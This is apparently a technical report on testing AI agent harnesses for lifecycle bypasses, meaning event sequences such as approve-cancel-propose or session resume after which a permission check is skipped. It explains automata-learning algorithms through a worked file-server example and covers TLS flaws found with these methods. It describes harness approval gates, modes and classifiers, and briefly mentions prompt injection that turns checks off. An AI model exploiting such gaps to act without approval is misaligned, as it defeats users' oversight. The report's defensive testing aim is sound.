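# Automata learning and state-machine fuzzing as tests for skipped permission checks in AI agent harnesses

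## What is an agent harness, and how can it have hidden states?

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns this text into actions. It sends the model each request, runs the tools the model calls, enforces permissions and manages the session. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses. People give them access to files, command lines and online accounts, so many harnesses wait for a person's approval before certain actions.

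Automata learning and state-machine fuzzing test software whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier. Automata learning sends a program many sequences of inputs and uses the replies to build a map of its states. State-machine fuzzing sends altered or reordered inputs while tracking the program's state. Researchers have used these methods on implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and found some that accepted messages in a forbidden order. Whether the methods could also find a harness that skips a permission check depends on what a harness does and what it stores between actions.

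Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering*, the broadest account of how harnesses work internally. They distinguish a harness (some writers say "scaffold") from an agent framework such as LangGraph, which is a library that developers import to build their own agents. None of the eleven harnesses runs on a general-purpose framework; each team wrote its own main loop.

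### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to publish a finished change, and the model replies with a request to run `git push`, the command that sends local work to a shared server. The command has not run yet. The harness has only structured text that names a tool and its arguments. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats such a reply as a request and leaves the decision to the harness's permission layer.

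*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which its author compared with Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026, describes the order in which Claude Code checks a tool call. Hooks, which are scripts that a user or an organisation has attached to an event, run first and can block the call outright. Claude Code then checks the permission rules, starting with deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific, so a rule that denies every `aws` command also blocks a harmless `aws` command on the allow list.

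If no rule settles the matter, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a session-wide setting that determines which actions need approval. Claude Code has six. Manual mode requires approval for most edits, commands and network access. Accept Edits allows file edits and a fixed set of file commands without approval. Plan mode is for reading and exploring, and it normally blocks edits to source files until the user approves a plan. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Don't Ask blocks any action that would otherwise prompt the user, and Bypass Permissions skips the ordinary prompts. Since version 2.1.283, most interactive sessions start in auto mode, so a call like this one may well run without a person reviewing it.

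In Manual mode, the push reaches an approval gate, where the harness must wait for a human decision before running the action. If the user agrees, the tool runs and changes the shared server. A change that a tool makes outside the harness is called a side effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of approval and stop controls in agent frameworks, treats a side effect as occurring once the tool can no longer undo it by itself, such as when it hands over an e-mail for delivery. A permission check must happen before that moment to prevent the side effect.

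The harness then returns the result, or a refusal, to the model as text, and the loop starts again. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness built to be embedded in other programs. That harness turns every denied or cancelled call into a result containing an instruction not to try the same thing by another route.

Other harnesses put their checks elsewhere, and some have very few. The table draws on the July 2026 source-code study and covers seven of its eleven systems.

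| Harness | What stands between a proposed call and its execution | What a sub-agent (a second agent started by the first) receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hooks, a classifier, then a question to the user | In the background, any call that would raise a question fails; in the foreground it can still ask |
| Codex CLI | Policy rules, hooks, a reviewing model, an operating-system sandbox | The parent's sandbox and policy |
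| Gemini CLI | One of four approval modes, plus a sandbox policy for each mode | Its own separate list of tools |
| Mistral Vibe | Settings per tool, path checks, hooks, session rules, then a question | The parent's stored permissions, in an exploring role only |
| OpenCode | Allows most actions inside the project; asks about outside folders and secret files | The parent's prohibitions, without its permissions |
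| Hermes | Pattern lists, with twelve patterns that stay blocked even when the user turns approvals off | Only tools the parent also has, minus six |
| Pi | Nothing by default | A separate process, started by an optional extension |

Barbaste and colleagues read the systems' code but did not run them side by side, so the table describes design rather than measured behaviour. Their account of Claude Code is based on a publicly circulated source snapshot from March 2026, and the product has changed since.

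### Events that change the next decision

The same `git push` can meet a different answer five minutes later, because ordinary events change what the harness will do next.

The first such event is start-up. A harness opens in a folder whose files may come from a stranger and may contain settings, hooks or tool definitions. Several harnesses hold these back until the user marks the folder as trusted. Joshi states the requirement as "No grants before trust". Claude Code also prevents a project's settings file from starting a session in auto mode or Bypass Permissions.

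In Claude Code, a user can cycle through permission modes with a keystroke, but approving a plan also changes the mode. Soldani notes that the session then leaves Plan mode for Manual, Accept Edits, auto or Bypass Permissions, depending on the option chosen and how the session began. The approval therefore also affects how often Claude Code asks for permission later. If the parent agent runs in Accept Edits, auto or Bypass Permissions, its sub-agents run in the same mode, and their own settings cannot override it.

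Nine of the eleven harnesses in the source-code study offer hooks. A hook can refuse a call, and in Mistral Vibe it can also rewrite the call's arguments before the permission check, so the harness may check a different call from the one the model generated.

An interruption can come at any point while the harness handles a tool call. *Sema Code* (2026), which describes a coding-agent engine, gives separate rules for interruptions at four points: after the model has planned its calls, just before a tool starts, while it runs, and after all the tools have finished but before the model's next step. The engine also records a user's refusal differently from a plain abort, because a refusal should stay in the conversation. *Agentao* treats cancellation as a separate runtime state and passes it on to the tools that can accept it, though some cannot.

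A checkpoint is a saved point to which a user can return the conversation, the files or both, but returning to it does not undo a push that has reached the server. Soldani describes resuming a saved session as a reconstruction from two sources. The conversation comes from the saved transcript, while the settings, policies and installed tools are those in place when the user resumes. The permission mode depends on how the user resumes. A user who types the session's ID generally gets back the mode in which the session ended, except that Bypass Permissions is never restored. A user who picks the same session from a list gets the mode of a new session, unless the old one ended in Plan mode. If the session used a custom agent whose definition no longer exists, it resumes with the default tools, which may be more than it had before.

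### States that no document lists

A Mealy machine is a simple model of behaviour that depends on history. It has a finite number of states, and in each state each input produces exactly one output and leads to exactly one next state. In symbols, it consists of a set of states *S* with a starting state *s*₀, a set of inputs *I*, a set of outputs *O*, and two functions, λ and δ. For input *i* in state *s*, λ(*s*, *i*) gives the output and δ(*s*, *i*) gives the next state. The table below describes an imaginary approval gate for a single tool. Each cell gives the output, then the next state.

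| State | Model proposes a call | User approves | User cancels | Tool finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | ask the user → Waiting | nothing → Idle | nothing → Idle | nothing → Idle |
| Waiting | turn the call away → Waiting | start the tool → Running | drop the call → Idle | nothing → Waiting |
| Running | turn the call away → Running | nothing → Running | stop the tool → Idle | return the result → Idle |

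Only one cell starts the tool, and it requires an approval. But programmers seldom write such a table. Suppose the program instead keeps a variable called "approved". It sets the variable to yes when the user approves and back to no when the tool finishes, and it starts any call proposed while the variable is yes. Nobody planned for cancellation, so if the user cancels while the tool is running, the variable stays at yes even though the program looks idle on the screen. The next proposed call then starts immediately, without asking the user for approval.

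This program has a fourth state, which differs from Idle in a single cell. Two states are different if some sequence of inputs would produce different outputs from them, whether or not anyone has named them. A program's hidden states are combinations of stored values that its programmers never considered separately. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 combinations. Most of these will be unreachable or will behave like one another, but the source code does not list which ones are reachable and behave differently.

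The definition also requires the same output every time, which a language model may not produce. The table therefore treats the model's proposal as an outside input, so that only the harness has to be predictable. This works less well when the permission check itself uses a second model, as in Claude Code's auto mode or Codex CLI with its reviewing model.

Real harnesses have many places where this kind of leftover state can occur. Gemini CLI moves each tool call through named stages (validating, executing, then completed or failed), but its permission mode and folder trust are separate pieces of state. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a harness called OpenDev with two front ends. The terminal version blocks while it waits for an approval, and the web version polls for one, so the same approval check exists in two forms with different timing. Harness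 code also changes quickly. Codex CLI, for example, grew from 621,000 to about 1.12 million lines between April and July 2026.

Joshi tried to write the missing list for one desktop harness, Crewroom, while also drawing on manual tests of ten others. The list contains 30 design decisions with 83 separate requirements. Several of the corner cases resemble the imaginary gate above. When the ways of ending a turn are scattered through the code, an exit that nobody listed can skip the hooks that should run at the end. If a list of open tool calls survives into the next turn, later results close the wrong entry. A path that continues a turn can miss the step counter, so the turn never reaches its limit. On a 30-item checklist, Crewroom met 11 items and failed 14, and five were not tested. This is one developer's assessment of one program, and most of the failures are unrelated to permissions.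 Still, Crewroom did not fully meet the item on stopping, which mainly requires that no new tool or request starts after a stop, even though the harness's author had set out to get such things right.

Bug reports give a broader but less precise picture. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 user-reported bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It traced 6.6% to the handling of state and context and 4.1% to permissions and security. Neither figure measures skipped checks. More than half of the permission bugs were operations that failed for lack of privileges, which is the opposite problem. Users also report what they notice, and a missing permission prompt is easy to miss.

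### Lifecycle bypasses and two neighbouring failures

A lifecycle bypass is a sequence of ordinary events, such as start, pause, cancel and resume, after which a harness acts without a check it should have made. In the imaginary gate, the sequence "propose, approve, cancel, propose" is a lifecycle bypass, even though users and models routinely take each of these steps and no single step is wrong.

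The words "should have made" exclude sessions where the user chose Bypass Permissions, which also runs tools without asking. A session in that condition is a lifecycle bypass only if it got there by a route that should have led somewhere else.

Two other failures can cause the same damage as a skipped check. The first is prompt injection, in which text in a web page or file leads the model to request something harmful. The harness may correctly ask for permission, but a tired user says yes. In the second, the check runs but gives the wrong answer, perhaps because a rule misreads a complicated shell command or a classifier mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one. A better model or more careful users would help with the first failure, and better rules would help with the second, but none of these would fix a check that never ran. The failures can also combine if injected text turns the checks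 off. Hermes guards against this by locking its approvals-off setting when the program loads, so that text planted in an extension cannot switch it on later.

A tester looking for a lifecycle bypass only needs to know that a command requires approval and check whether the tool ever runs without that approval. The tester does not need to judge whether the command is dangerous.

### How far the analogy with network protocols goes

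Researchers have asked a similar question about network protocols. In SSH, the protocol for logging in to a remote computer, the two sides agree on encryption keys, the user proves who they are, and only then does the server open a command line. Security depends on this order. If a server could open the command line before the user proved who they were, it would still look normal to anyone who logged in the usual way. The fault would show only when someone sent the steps in an unusual order. A harness has a similar sequence, in which folder trust, rules, mode and approval come before the side effect.

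The analogy is weaker in one important respect, because harnesses have no written standard. TLS and SSH do, and many independent programs implement them, so a tester who recovers the state machine of a TLS server can compare it with the standard or with other servers. Joshi observes that most harness decisions are "made in code and rarely written down", and every team in the source-code study built its own loop, so there is no common code to use as a reference either. Codex CLI has copied the names of Claude Code's hook events almost word for word, but the shared names don't specify what must happen in which order.

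Some vendor documentation is detailed. Anthropic's index for Claude Code listed 203 pages in November 2026, but Soldani could not establish from those pages whether clearing a conversation also removes its scheduled tasks. *Stop Means Stop* found no framework documentation telling developers that a run's other actions can go ahead while one waits for approval.

Without a standard, the same behaviour can also be correct in one harness and a flaw in another. Pi runs its built-in tools without asking, a deliberate choice explained in its documentation, but doing so in Claude Code's Manual mode would be a serious flaw. A harness also checks permissions repeatedly, whereas a TLS connection completes its opening exchange once, and permissions granted earlier may properly carry over to later calls. So a tester has to decide, for each harness, which approvals should survive which events. Individual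 researchers have begun to propose written requirements, including Joshi's list and a contract for checkpoint, interrupt and resume in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), but no harness maker has to follow them.

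## How does automata learning recover a state machine from a black box?

The leftover state in the imaginary approval gate was easy to spot because the program's variable was visible. A tester who cannot read the code, or who has a million lines of it to read, has only the inputs and the replies. Automata learning uses only these to build a Mealy machine that gives the same replies as the program.

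Most of the algorithms in use descend from L*, which *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced. In L*, a learner can send two kinds of query to a teacher who knows the machine. An output query is a sequence of inputs, run from a fresh start, and the teacher answers with the sequence of outputs. (Angluin's machines could only accept or reject a sequence, so the original name was "membership query".) An equivalence query proposes a complete guess at the machine, called a hypothesis. The teacher either confirms the hypothesis or returns a counterexample, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the machine disagree. No real program comes with such a teacher, so in practice testing replaces the equivalence query.

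### A file server that counts sessions

A hypothetical file server accepts three inputs: log in, read and log out. It counts open sessions, up to a maximum of two. Logging in adds one, logging out removes one, and a read returns the file whenever the count is above zero. Each cell below gives the output, then the next state.

| State | Log in | Read | Log out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No session | ok → One session | denied → No session | denied → No session |
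| One session | ok → Two sessions | file → One session | ok → No session |
| Two sessions | ok → Two sessions | file → Two sessions | ok → One session |

The flaw is in the bottom right cell. A user who logs in twice, perhaps by double-clicking the button, and then logs out once can still read the file. Each step is ordinary, as in a lifecycle bypass. The learner has no access to this table and can only send the three inputs and restart the server.

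### Filling the observation table

L* records the server's replies in an observation table. Each row is a sequence of inputs that brings the server into some state, each column is a sequence of inputs sent afterwards, and each cell holds the outputs to those later inputs. If two rows differ in any cell, their sequences must lead to different states. In the Mealy-machine form of L*, the table starts with one column for each input.

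The upper part of the table holds the sequences that L* currently uses to represent states. The lower part holds each of those sequences extended by one input, which L* needs to work out where the transitions lead.

At the start, the upper part has one row, for the empty sequence (a freshly started server). The lower part has one row each for "log in", "read" and "log out". With three columns, the table has twelve cells. The fresh server's row is ok, denied, denied, but the row for "log in" is ok, file, ok.

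A table is closed when every lower row equals some upper row. This one is not closed because "log in" leads to a state that the upper part lacks. L* therefore moves "log in" to the upper part and adds its three extensions below, which adds nine cells to the table.

| Part | Inputs sent so far | Log in | Read | Log out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (none) | ok | denied | denied |
| Upper | log in | ok | file | ok |
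| Lower | read | ok | denied | denied |
| Lower | log out | ok | denied | denied |
| Lower | log in, log in | ok | file | ok |
| Lower | log in, read | ok | file | ok |
| Lower | log in, log out | ok | denied | denied |

The table is now closed. L* also requires it to be consistent, which means that if two upper rows are equal, appending the same input to both of their sequences must give equal rows. Otherwise, L* could treat two sequences as the same state even though the same next input leads to different states. The two upper rows here differ, so the table is consistent.

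L* can now build a hypothesis from the table. Each distinct upper row becomes a state, and the row for the empty sequence is the starting state. A state's output for an input is the entry in that input's column of its row. To find the next state, L* adds the input to the row's sequence and finds the upper row that matches the longer sequence's row. For example, "log in, log out" has the same row as the empty sequence, so logging out after logging in leads back to the starting state.

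The result has only two states, logged out and logged in, and wrongly merges one open session with two. The table's columns are all single inputs, and each input gets the same reply whether one or two sessions are open, so the table cannot separate the two cases. Most people would draw the same two-state diagram from the server's manual.

### The counterexample

The learner submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query. The shortest counterexamples have four inputs, and one of them is "log in, log in, log out, read". The hypothesis predicts ok, ok, ok, denied, but the server replies ok, ok, ok, file.

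Angluin's L* adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the upper part, which now has five rows. With their extensions there are nine new rows and 27 new cells. The table is still closed, but it is no longer consistent. "Log in" and "log in, log in" have equal rows, yet after one more "log out" the first gives "denied" for a read and the second gives the file. L* turns this difference into a new column, "log out, read", and fills it in for all sixteen rows. The upper part then looks like this:

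| Inputs sent so far | Log in | Read | Log out | Log out, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | ok | denied | denied | denied, denied |
| log in | ok | file | ok | ok, denied |
| log in, log in | ok | file | ok | ok, file |
| log in, log in, log out | ok | file | ok | ok, denied |
| log in, log in, log out, read | ok | file | ok | ok, denied |

There are three distinct rows, and each of the eleven lower rows matches one of them. The second hypothesis therefore has three states and is identical to the server's real machine, so the second equivalence query succeeds. The learned machine contains a transition in which logging out leaves a session open. L* does not mark this as a security flaw, so someone has to notice it.

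The learner filled 12, 9, 27 and then 16 cells, using one output query per cell, for a total of 64 queries. Some were redundant, because the reply to a long sequence includes the replies to all its prefixes. A learner that stores the replies it receives and sends longer sequences first needs 50 queries.

D'Souza's course slides, *Model Learning* (2020), work through the original yes-or-no version of L* on a slightly larger machine, which checks whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s. L* makes two wrong hypotheses, and the table becomes inconsistent after each counterexample, as it did in the example above. Every counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so if the real machine has *n* states, at most *n* − 1 equivalence queries can fail.

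### What later algorithms save

Adding every beginning of the counterexample creates redundant rows. Two of the five upper rows above represent the same state as "log in". Longer counterexamples add more redundant rows, and random testing can produce very long ones. With ten inputs, a 100-step counterexample adds about 1,000 rows and at least 10,000 cells to the table.

Rivest and Schapire found that a single column is enough. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a short proof. The learner replaces the first few inputs of the counterexample with the sequence that the table uses for the state the hypothesis reaches after them. The server gives the surprising answer if the learner replaces nothing, and the answer the hypothesis predicted if it replaces everything up to the last input. Somewhere in between,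 replacing one more input must change the answer. At that point the hypothesis has merged two different states, and the remaining inputs tell them apart. A binary search finds the point in about log₂ *m* queries for a counterexample of length *m*, so a counterexample of 100 steps needs about seven.

In the file server, the change occurs when "log in" replaces "log in, log in". The sequence "log in, log out, read" ends in "denied", while "log in, log in, log out, read" ends in the file. The learner adds "log out, read" as a column, finds that the row for "log in, log in" no longer matches any upper row, and moves it up. No two upper rows are ever equal, so the learner doesn't need the consistency check. The table ends with 40 cells, and a learner that reuses its replies needs 30 queries instead of 50.

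For *n* states, *k* inputs and a longest counterexample of length *m*, this approach needs on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* output queries. The first term comes from the machine's *kn* transitions, because the learner may have to rule out *n* − 1 wrong target states for each one. The second term covers the binary searches. With 20 states, 10 inputs and counterexamples of 100 steps, the two terms are 4,000 and about 130, ignoring constant factors.

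TTT (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014, *The TTT Algorithm*) has the same bound but removes redundancy from how the learner stores its observations. It replaces the table with a decision tree in which each branching point holds one test sequence. To identify a state, the learner follows a single path down the tree instead of filling in a whole row of the table. TTT also replaces long test sequences left over from long counterexamples with shorter ones, which keeps later queries shorter.

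L#, which Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, introduced, starts from the observation that a learner can prove two states different but can never prove them equal by experiment. It keeps every reply in an observation tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a path. Two nodes of the tree are apart if the learner has tried the same inputs from both and received different outputs. Later observations cannot undo this. The learner keeps a set of nodes, the basis, that are all apart from one another and so must be different states of the real machine. The nodes one step beyond the basis form the frontier. Four rules then drive the algorithm:

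- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it is a new state and joins the basis.
- If the learner has not yet tried some input from a basis node, it tries it.
- If a frontier node could still be either of two basis nodes, the learner sends from it the inputs that separate those two. Whatever comes back must differ from at least one of them.
- If every frontier node has a possible match in the basis and no input is missing, the learner builds a hypothesis and submits it.

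On the file server, L# first sends each input once and proposes a machine with a single state. The counterexample "log in, read" shows that logging in leads to a second state. Seven more queries settle the transitions and give the same two-state hypothesis as before. The four-step counterexample then shows that "log in, log in" and "log in" lead to different states, and five more queries complete the three-state machine. L# uses 15 output queries in total if it picks the most informative test each time, compared with 30 and 50. But it submits one more hypothesis, and each submission can take a lot of work.

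The worst-case bound for L# is again *kn*² + *n* log *m*. On models of real SSH, TCP, TLS and bank-card software with up to 66 states, Vaandrager and colleagues found that it needed only between *kn* and 4*kn* queries. Basic L# did no better than TTT in these experiments, but a version that chooses each input based on the previous output was among the fastest on every model. When the experiments also counted the inputs used to check hypotheses, all the algorithms performed similarly, because checking used most of the inputs. Progress in learning algorithms since 1987 has therefore mostly reduced the inputs used for learning, which are the smaller share of the total.

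### The mapper and the reset

A learner sends abstract inputs such as "log in", but a server needs a message with a user name, a password and perhaps a token from an earlier reply. A mapper translates between the two. It fills in the concrete values, stores those that later messages must repeat, and reduces a reply such as "Welcome, session 8841" to "ok".

A learned model describes the program only in terms of the mapper's abstract inputs and outputs, so the mapper's design determines what the learner can find. If "log in" always uses the same account, a state that needs two users will never appear in the model. If the mapper reports a refused read and a read of an empty file as the same output, the learner cannot tell them apart. An abstraction that is too coarse can also cause the same abstract sequence to produce different outputs on different occasions, and the basic algorithms cannot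 learn from contradictory answers.

The mapper can include hardware. D'Souza's slides cover the e.dentifier2, a handheld smartcard reader for Internet banking. Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot, controlled by a learning program, to press the reader's keys. The state machine learned from one version of the reader had four states and revealed a security flaw. The flaw was gone in the newer version, whose learned machine had three states.

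Every output query must also begin in the same state, so the learner needs a reliable reset. Closing the network connection would not reset the file server if the server kept the session count. A plain "read" would then return "denied" in one query and the file in the next, depending on the state left by the previous query. An agent harness that stores sessions, settings and granted permissions on disk would have the same problem.

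Resets also take time, and learning needs many of them. The bank-card study in D'Souza's slides used between 855 and 1,696 queries per card to learn models of four to eight states. Groz and colleagues developed a learner that works without resets, using input sequences whose outputs show which state the machine has reached. According to Vaandrager and colleagues, this learner is competitive with a descendant of L* on benchmarks, but its performance can vary hugely between machines of similar size and structure.

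### Testing in place of the teacher

Nobody can answer an equivalence query for a black box, so testers approximate it by conformance testing. They generate a set of input sequences from the hypothesis, run them on the program and compare the outputs. Any mismatch is a counterexample, which the learner uses to continue learning. If every output matches, learning stops, even though the hypothesis may still be wrong. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) points out that for any finite set of tests, there is a different machine that passes all of them.

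The W-method is a systematic way of choosing the tests so that a definite, conditional guarantee remains. The tester first assumes a limit *d* on how many states the hypothesis might be missing. Each test then has three parts:

1. a sequence that reaches one of the hypothesis's states;
2. any sequence of up to *d* + 1 inputs;
3. a sequence from a set *W*, chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis respond differently to at least one member.

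The tests include every combination of the three. Let *n* be the number of states in the hypothesis. If the program behaves like a Mealy machine with at most *n* + *d* states and passes every test, the hypothesis is correct for input sequences of any length. Kruger and colleagues call such a set of tests *k*-complete, writing *k* for *d*.

The first parts of the tests already reach *n* different states of the program. Each further step must uncover at least one new state until none are left, so *d* steps are enough to reach any missing ones. The extra step in *d* + 1 tries every transition out of those states, and the sequences from *W* check where each transition led.

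The W-method can wrongly accept the two-state hypothesis for the file server if the tester sets the limit on states too low. The input "read" alone distinguishes the hypothesis's two states, so *W* needs only that input. If the tester assumes that the server has at most two states, then *d* = 0, and the observation table already contains the replies to every test the W-method generates. The hypothesis passes and learning stops, so the tester doesn't discover that a user can read the file after logging out.

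With *d* = 1, there are fifteen new sequences to run, and only "log in, log in, log out, read" fails. The first "log in" reaches the second state, the next "log in" enters the missing state, "log out" takes the faulty transition, and "read" exposes it. Each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs, so testers of large programs often settle for a small limit or random tests.

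Random tests can reach deeper than a systematic set of the same size, but they give no comparable guarantee. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) used problems from a software-verification contest to compare conformance testing with a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs and monitors their effects. The fuzzer found no further counterexamples for one group of problems, which supported the learned models, but for the other group it reached error states that the learner had missed.

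The guarantee also holds only if the program is deterministic, every reset is complete, and the chosen alphabet includes every input that matters. A forbidden sequence that appears in the learned model and works when replayed on the program is a real fault, however many states the program has. If the model contains no such sequence, the tester can conclude that the program has none only if the assumed limit on the number of states is correct, and a black-box tester has no direct way to check that limit.

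### Tools for active learning

Few testers need to write these algorithms themselves. *LearnLib* (Frohme, Howar and Steffen, 2025) describes an open-source Java library that includes L*, TTT and L#. The user defines the inputs and connects the library to the program. The library supplies the rest, including caches that prevent repeated queries, support for running queries on several copies of the program at once, and a choice of conformance tests such as the W-method. The user can also chain tests, for instance checking a list of critical sequences before the systematic tests.

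The main alternative to LearnLib is AALpy, a Python library that can also learn non-deterministic and stochastic systems (Rahman and Eisty, 2025, *Beyond Pass/Fail*). That could matter for programs whose replies vary from run to run. Frohme and colleagues know of no other tool that is actively developed and maintained, and they list seven whose development has stopped or stalled, or which have had no stable release. Outside network protocols, researchers have applied active learning to the text editor Neovim and the version-control program Git, according to Kruger and colleagues, so the approach is not limited to software with a published message format.

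### Learning from recorded logs

All of these methods are active, because the learner chooses what to send. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) defines passive learning as learning without interacting with the system. A passive learner looks for a small machine that could have produced a fixed set of recorded runs. Finding the smallest such machine is NP-hard, so practical tools usually arrange the recordings in a tree and merge states that do not contradict each other.

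Passive learning needs no reset and no way to drive the program, and it cannot cause side effects. These are strong reasons to start with the logs if the program sends e-mails or changes files.

A passive learner may find no contradiction in the logs only because nobody tried the sequence that would reveal one. Logs of the file server would contain thousands of runs of "log in, read, log out". Some users would log in twice, but few would then log out once and attempt a read, since they would believe they had left. Without such a run, a passive learner merges the one-session and two-session states and produces the same faulty two-state machine that L* did. L* can correct the mistake by sending another query, but a passive learner has to wait for a user to try the sequence by accident.

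The two approaches can also work together. Frohme and colleagues describe using an active learner to build a model, then a monitor to compare that model with the program in daily use. When the program departs from the model, perhaps after days of operation, the recorded run becomes a counterexample and learning resumes where it stopped. They recommend TTT for this because it handles very long counterexamples well. The monitor thus serves as a slow but realistic equivalence query, limited to the sequences that users produce.

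## What did learned state machines reveal in TLS?

*Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (De Ruiter and Poll, 2015) applied automata learning to TLS and found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations tested. The earlier studies of bank cards and handheld card readers had confirmed one known flaw but found no new ones.

### The handshake

In TLS 1.2 and earlier, a client (such as a browser) and a server open a connection with a fixed exchange of messages called the handshake. When they use RSA encryption to agree on keys, it runs as follows:

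1. The client sends a ClientHello, which lists the TLS versions and encryption methods it supports.
2. The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choice, followed by its certificate and a ServerHelloDone.
3. The client encrypts a secret with the server's public key and sends it in a ClientKeyExchange. Both sides derive their session keys from this secret.
4. The client sends a ChangeCipherSpec, a short signal that it will encrypt everything from now on.
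5. The client sends a Finished message with a keyed hash of all the handshake messages so far. The server compares it with a hash of its own record, which should reveal any tampering.
6. The server sends its own ChangeCipherSpec and Finished, and the two sides can exchange application data.

If they use Diffie–Hellman key exchange instead, the server also sends a ServerKeyExchange after its certificate. It signs this message with its private key, which proves that it owns the certificate.

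### Fourteen models from nine implementations

De Ruiter and Poll used LearnLib with a version of L* and used the W-method to approximate equivalence queries, allowing for two missing states. Their main server alphabet had eight inputs: ClientHello, an empty client certificate, ClientKeyExchange, ChangeCipherSpec, Finished, application data, empty application data, and HeartbeatRequest, which belongs to an extension that keeps idle connections open. A larger alphabet of twelve inputs added Diffie–Hellman and client authentication.

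Their mapper was almost a TLS implementation, except that it would send any message at any time. It kept only what it needed to build the next message, such as the current keys and whether either side had sent a ChangeCipherSpec. Before testing a server, it fetched the server's public key and preferred encryption method, so it had values to use in later messages even when the learner skipped the opening ones. It reported the server's TLS messages and error alerts to the learner, along with three outputs of its own: no reply, a reply it could not decrypt, and a closed connection.

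Whether the mapper records "no reply" depends on how long it waits. A wait of 100 milliseconds was enough for most servers, but miTLS, an implementation with a formal proof of correctness, needed 1,500 milliseconds. With a shorter wait, a late reply looked like the answer to the next message, and miTLS seemed to behave differently from run to run.

The table gives the results for servers. De Ruiter and Poll count each test sequence in the equivalence check as one "equivalence query", so the last column gives the number of tests, not the number of hypotheses checked.

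| Server | Inputs | States | Minutes | Output queries | Equivalence tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 8 | 12 | 45 | 1,370 | 5,613 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 456 | 1,347 |
| mbed TLS 1.3.10 | 8 | 8 | 39 | 520 | 2,939 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1g | 7 | 16 | 31 | 1,016 | 4,171 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 7 | 11 | 16 | 680 | 2,348 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1l | 7 | 10 | 14 | 624 | 2,249 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 350 | 902 |
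| Java (JSSE) 1.8.0_25 | 8 | 9 | 41 | 584 | 2,458 |
| Java (JSSE) 1.8.0_31 | 8 | 9 | 39 | 584 | 2,176 |
| miTLS 0.1.3 | 8 | 6 | 53 | 392 | 517 |
| NSS 3.17.4 | 8 | 8 | 196 | 520 | 5,329 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 8 | 6 | 18 | 392 | 517 |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 8 | 9 | 496 | 584 | 26,353 |
| nqsb-TLS 0.4.0 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 399 | 1,835 |

De Ruiter and Poll dropped heartbeat requests from the input alphabet for OpenSSL, leaving only seven inputs. OpenSSL stored the heartbeat requests it received during the handshake and answered them all afterwards, so each extra request created a new state and the model would have been infinite.

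The output query counts match the size of the observation table described earlier. A server with seven states and eight inputs needs 57 rows, one for the start and one for each of its 56 transitions. With eight columns, one per input, the table has 456 cells, which is the query count for GnuTLS 3.3.12. Ten of the fourteen counts follow this formula, so a single input could apparently distinguish any two states in those servers. The exceptions are GnuTLS 3.3.8 and the three OpenSSL 1.0.1 versions, where some states differed only in their replies to longer sequences.

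### Why a closed connection saves so many tests

Once a server has closed a connection, every further message gets the same result, but the ordinary W-method keeps sending them. With twelve inputs and an allowance for two missing states, it tries all 1,728 sequences of three inputs from every state of the hypothesis. If the first input closes the connection, the 144 possible continuations can't reveal anything new.

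De Ruiter and Poll changed the method to skip any test that continues after the connection closes. With the fuller alphabet on GnuTLS 3.3.12, this cut the number of equivalence tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the total time from 4 hours 9 minutes to 27 minutes. The saving was large because a strict TLS server closes the connection after almost any out-of-order message. RSA BSAFE for C, which does not close the connection at the end of the protocol, needed 26,353 tests, more than ten times as many as Java's server with the same number of states.

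Kruger and colleagues have since proved that the shortcut is safe if both the program and the hypothesis return only errors after a first error. A tester can then cut every test at that first error without weakening the W-method's guarantee. A tester who knows in advance that certain sequences must fail can stop just before the error and shorten the tests further.

Agent harnesses will benefit less, because a refused tool call usually does not end the session.

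### The flaws and how they showed

De Ruiter and Poll inspected the models by eye. They looked for unexpected paths to an exchange of application data, then for extra states, then for odd replies such as a "Bad record MAC" alert, which usually means the two sides are using different keys.

The model learned from GnuTLS 3.3.8 had a second set of states alongside the normal handshake. A HeartbeatRequest sent during the handshake moved the server into this "shadow" copy, where the handshake seemed to continue but failed at the Finished message. This happened because GnuTLS stored the handshake messages for the final hash in a buffer and emptied it whenever a heartbeat arrived. The hash then no longer protected the earlier messages against tampering. To exploit this, an attacker would have to make both sides empty their buffers at the same time, which de Ruiter and Poll thought might be hard.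 The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.3.9, and the model of 3.3.12 had no shadow states.

JSSE, the TLS library that comes with Java, had two paths to application data, the normal handshake and one that left out the client's ChangeCipherSpec. On the second path, the server encrypted its own data but accepted unencrypted data from the client, while the applications at both ends would have treated the connection as secure. The client side had the same problem. Worse, it accepted a Finished message at any point after the ServerHello, so an attacker could avoid proving the server's identity altogether. Oracle fixed the flaw, CVE-2014-6593, in January 2015.

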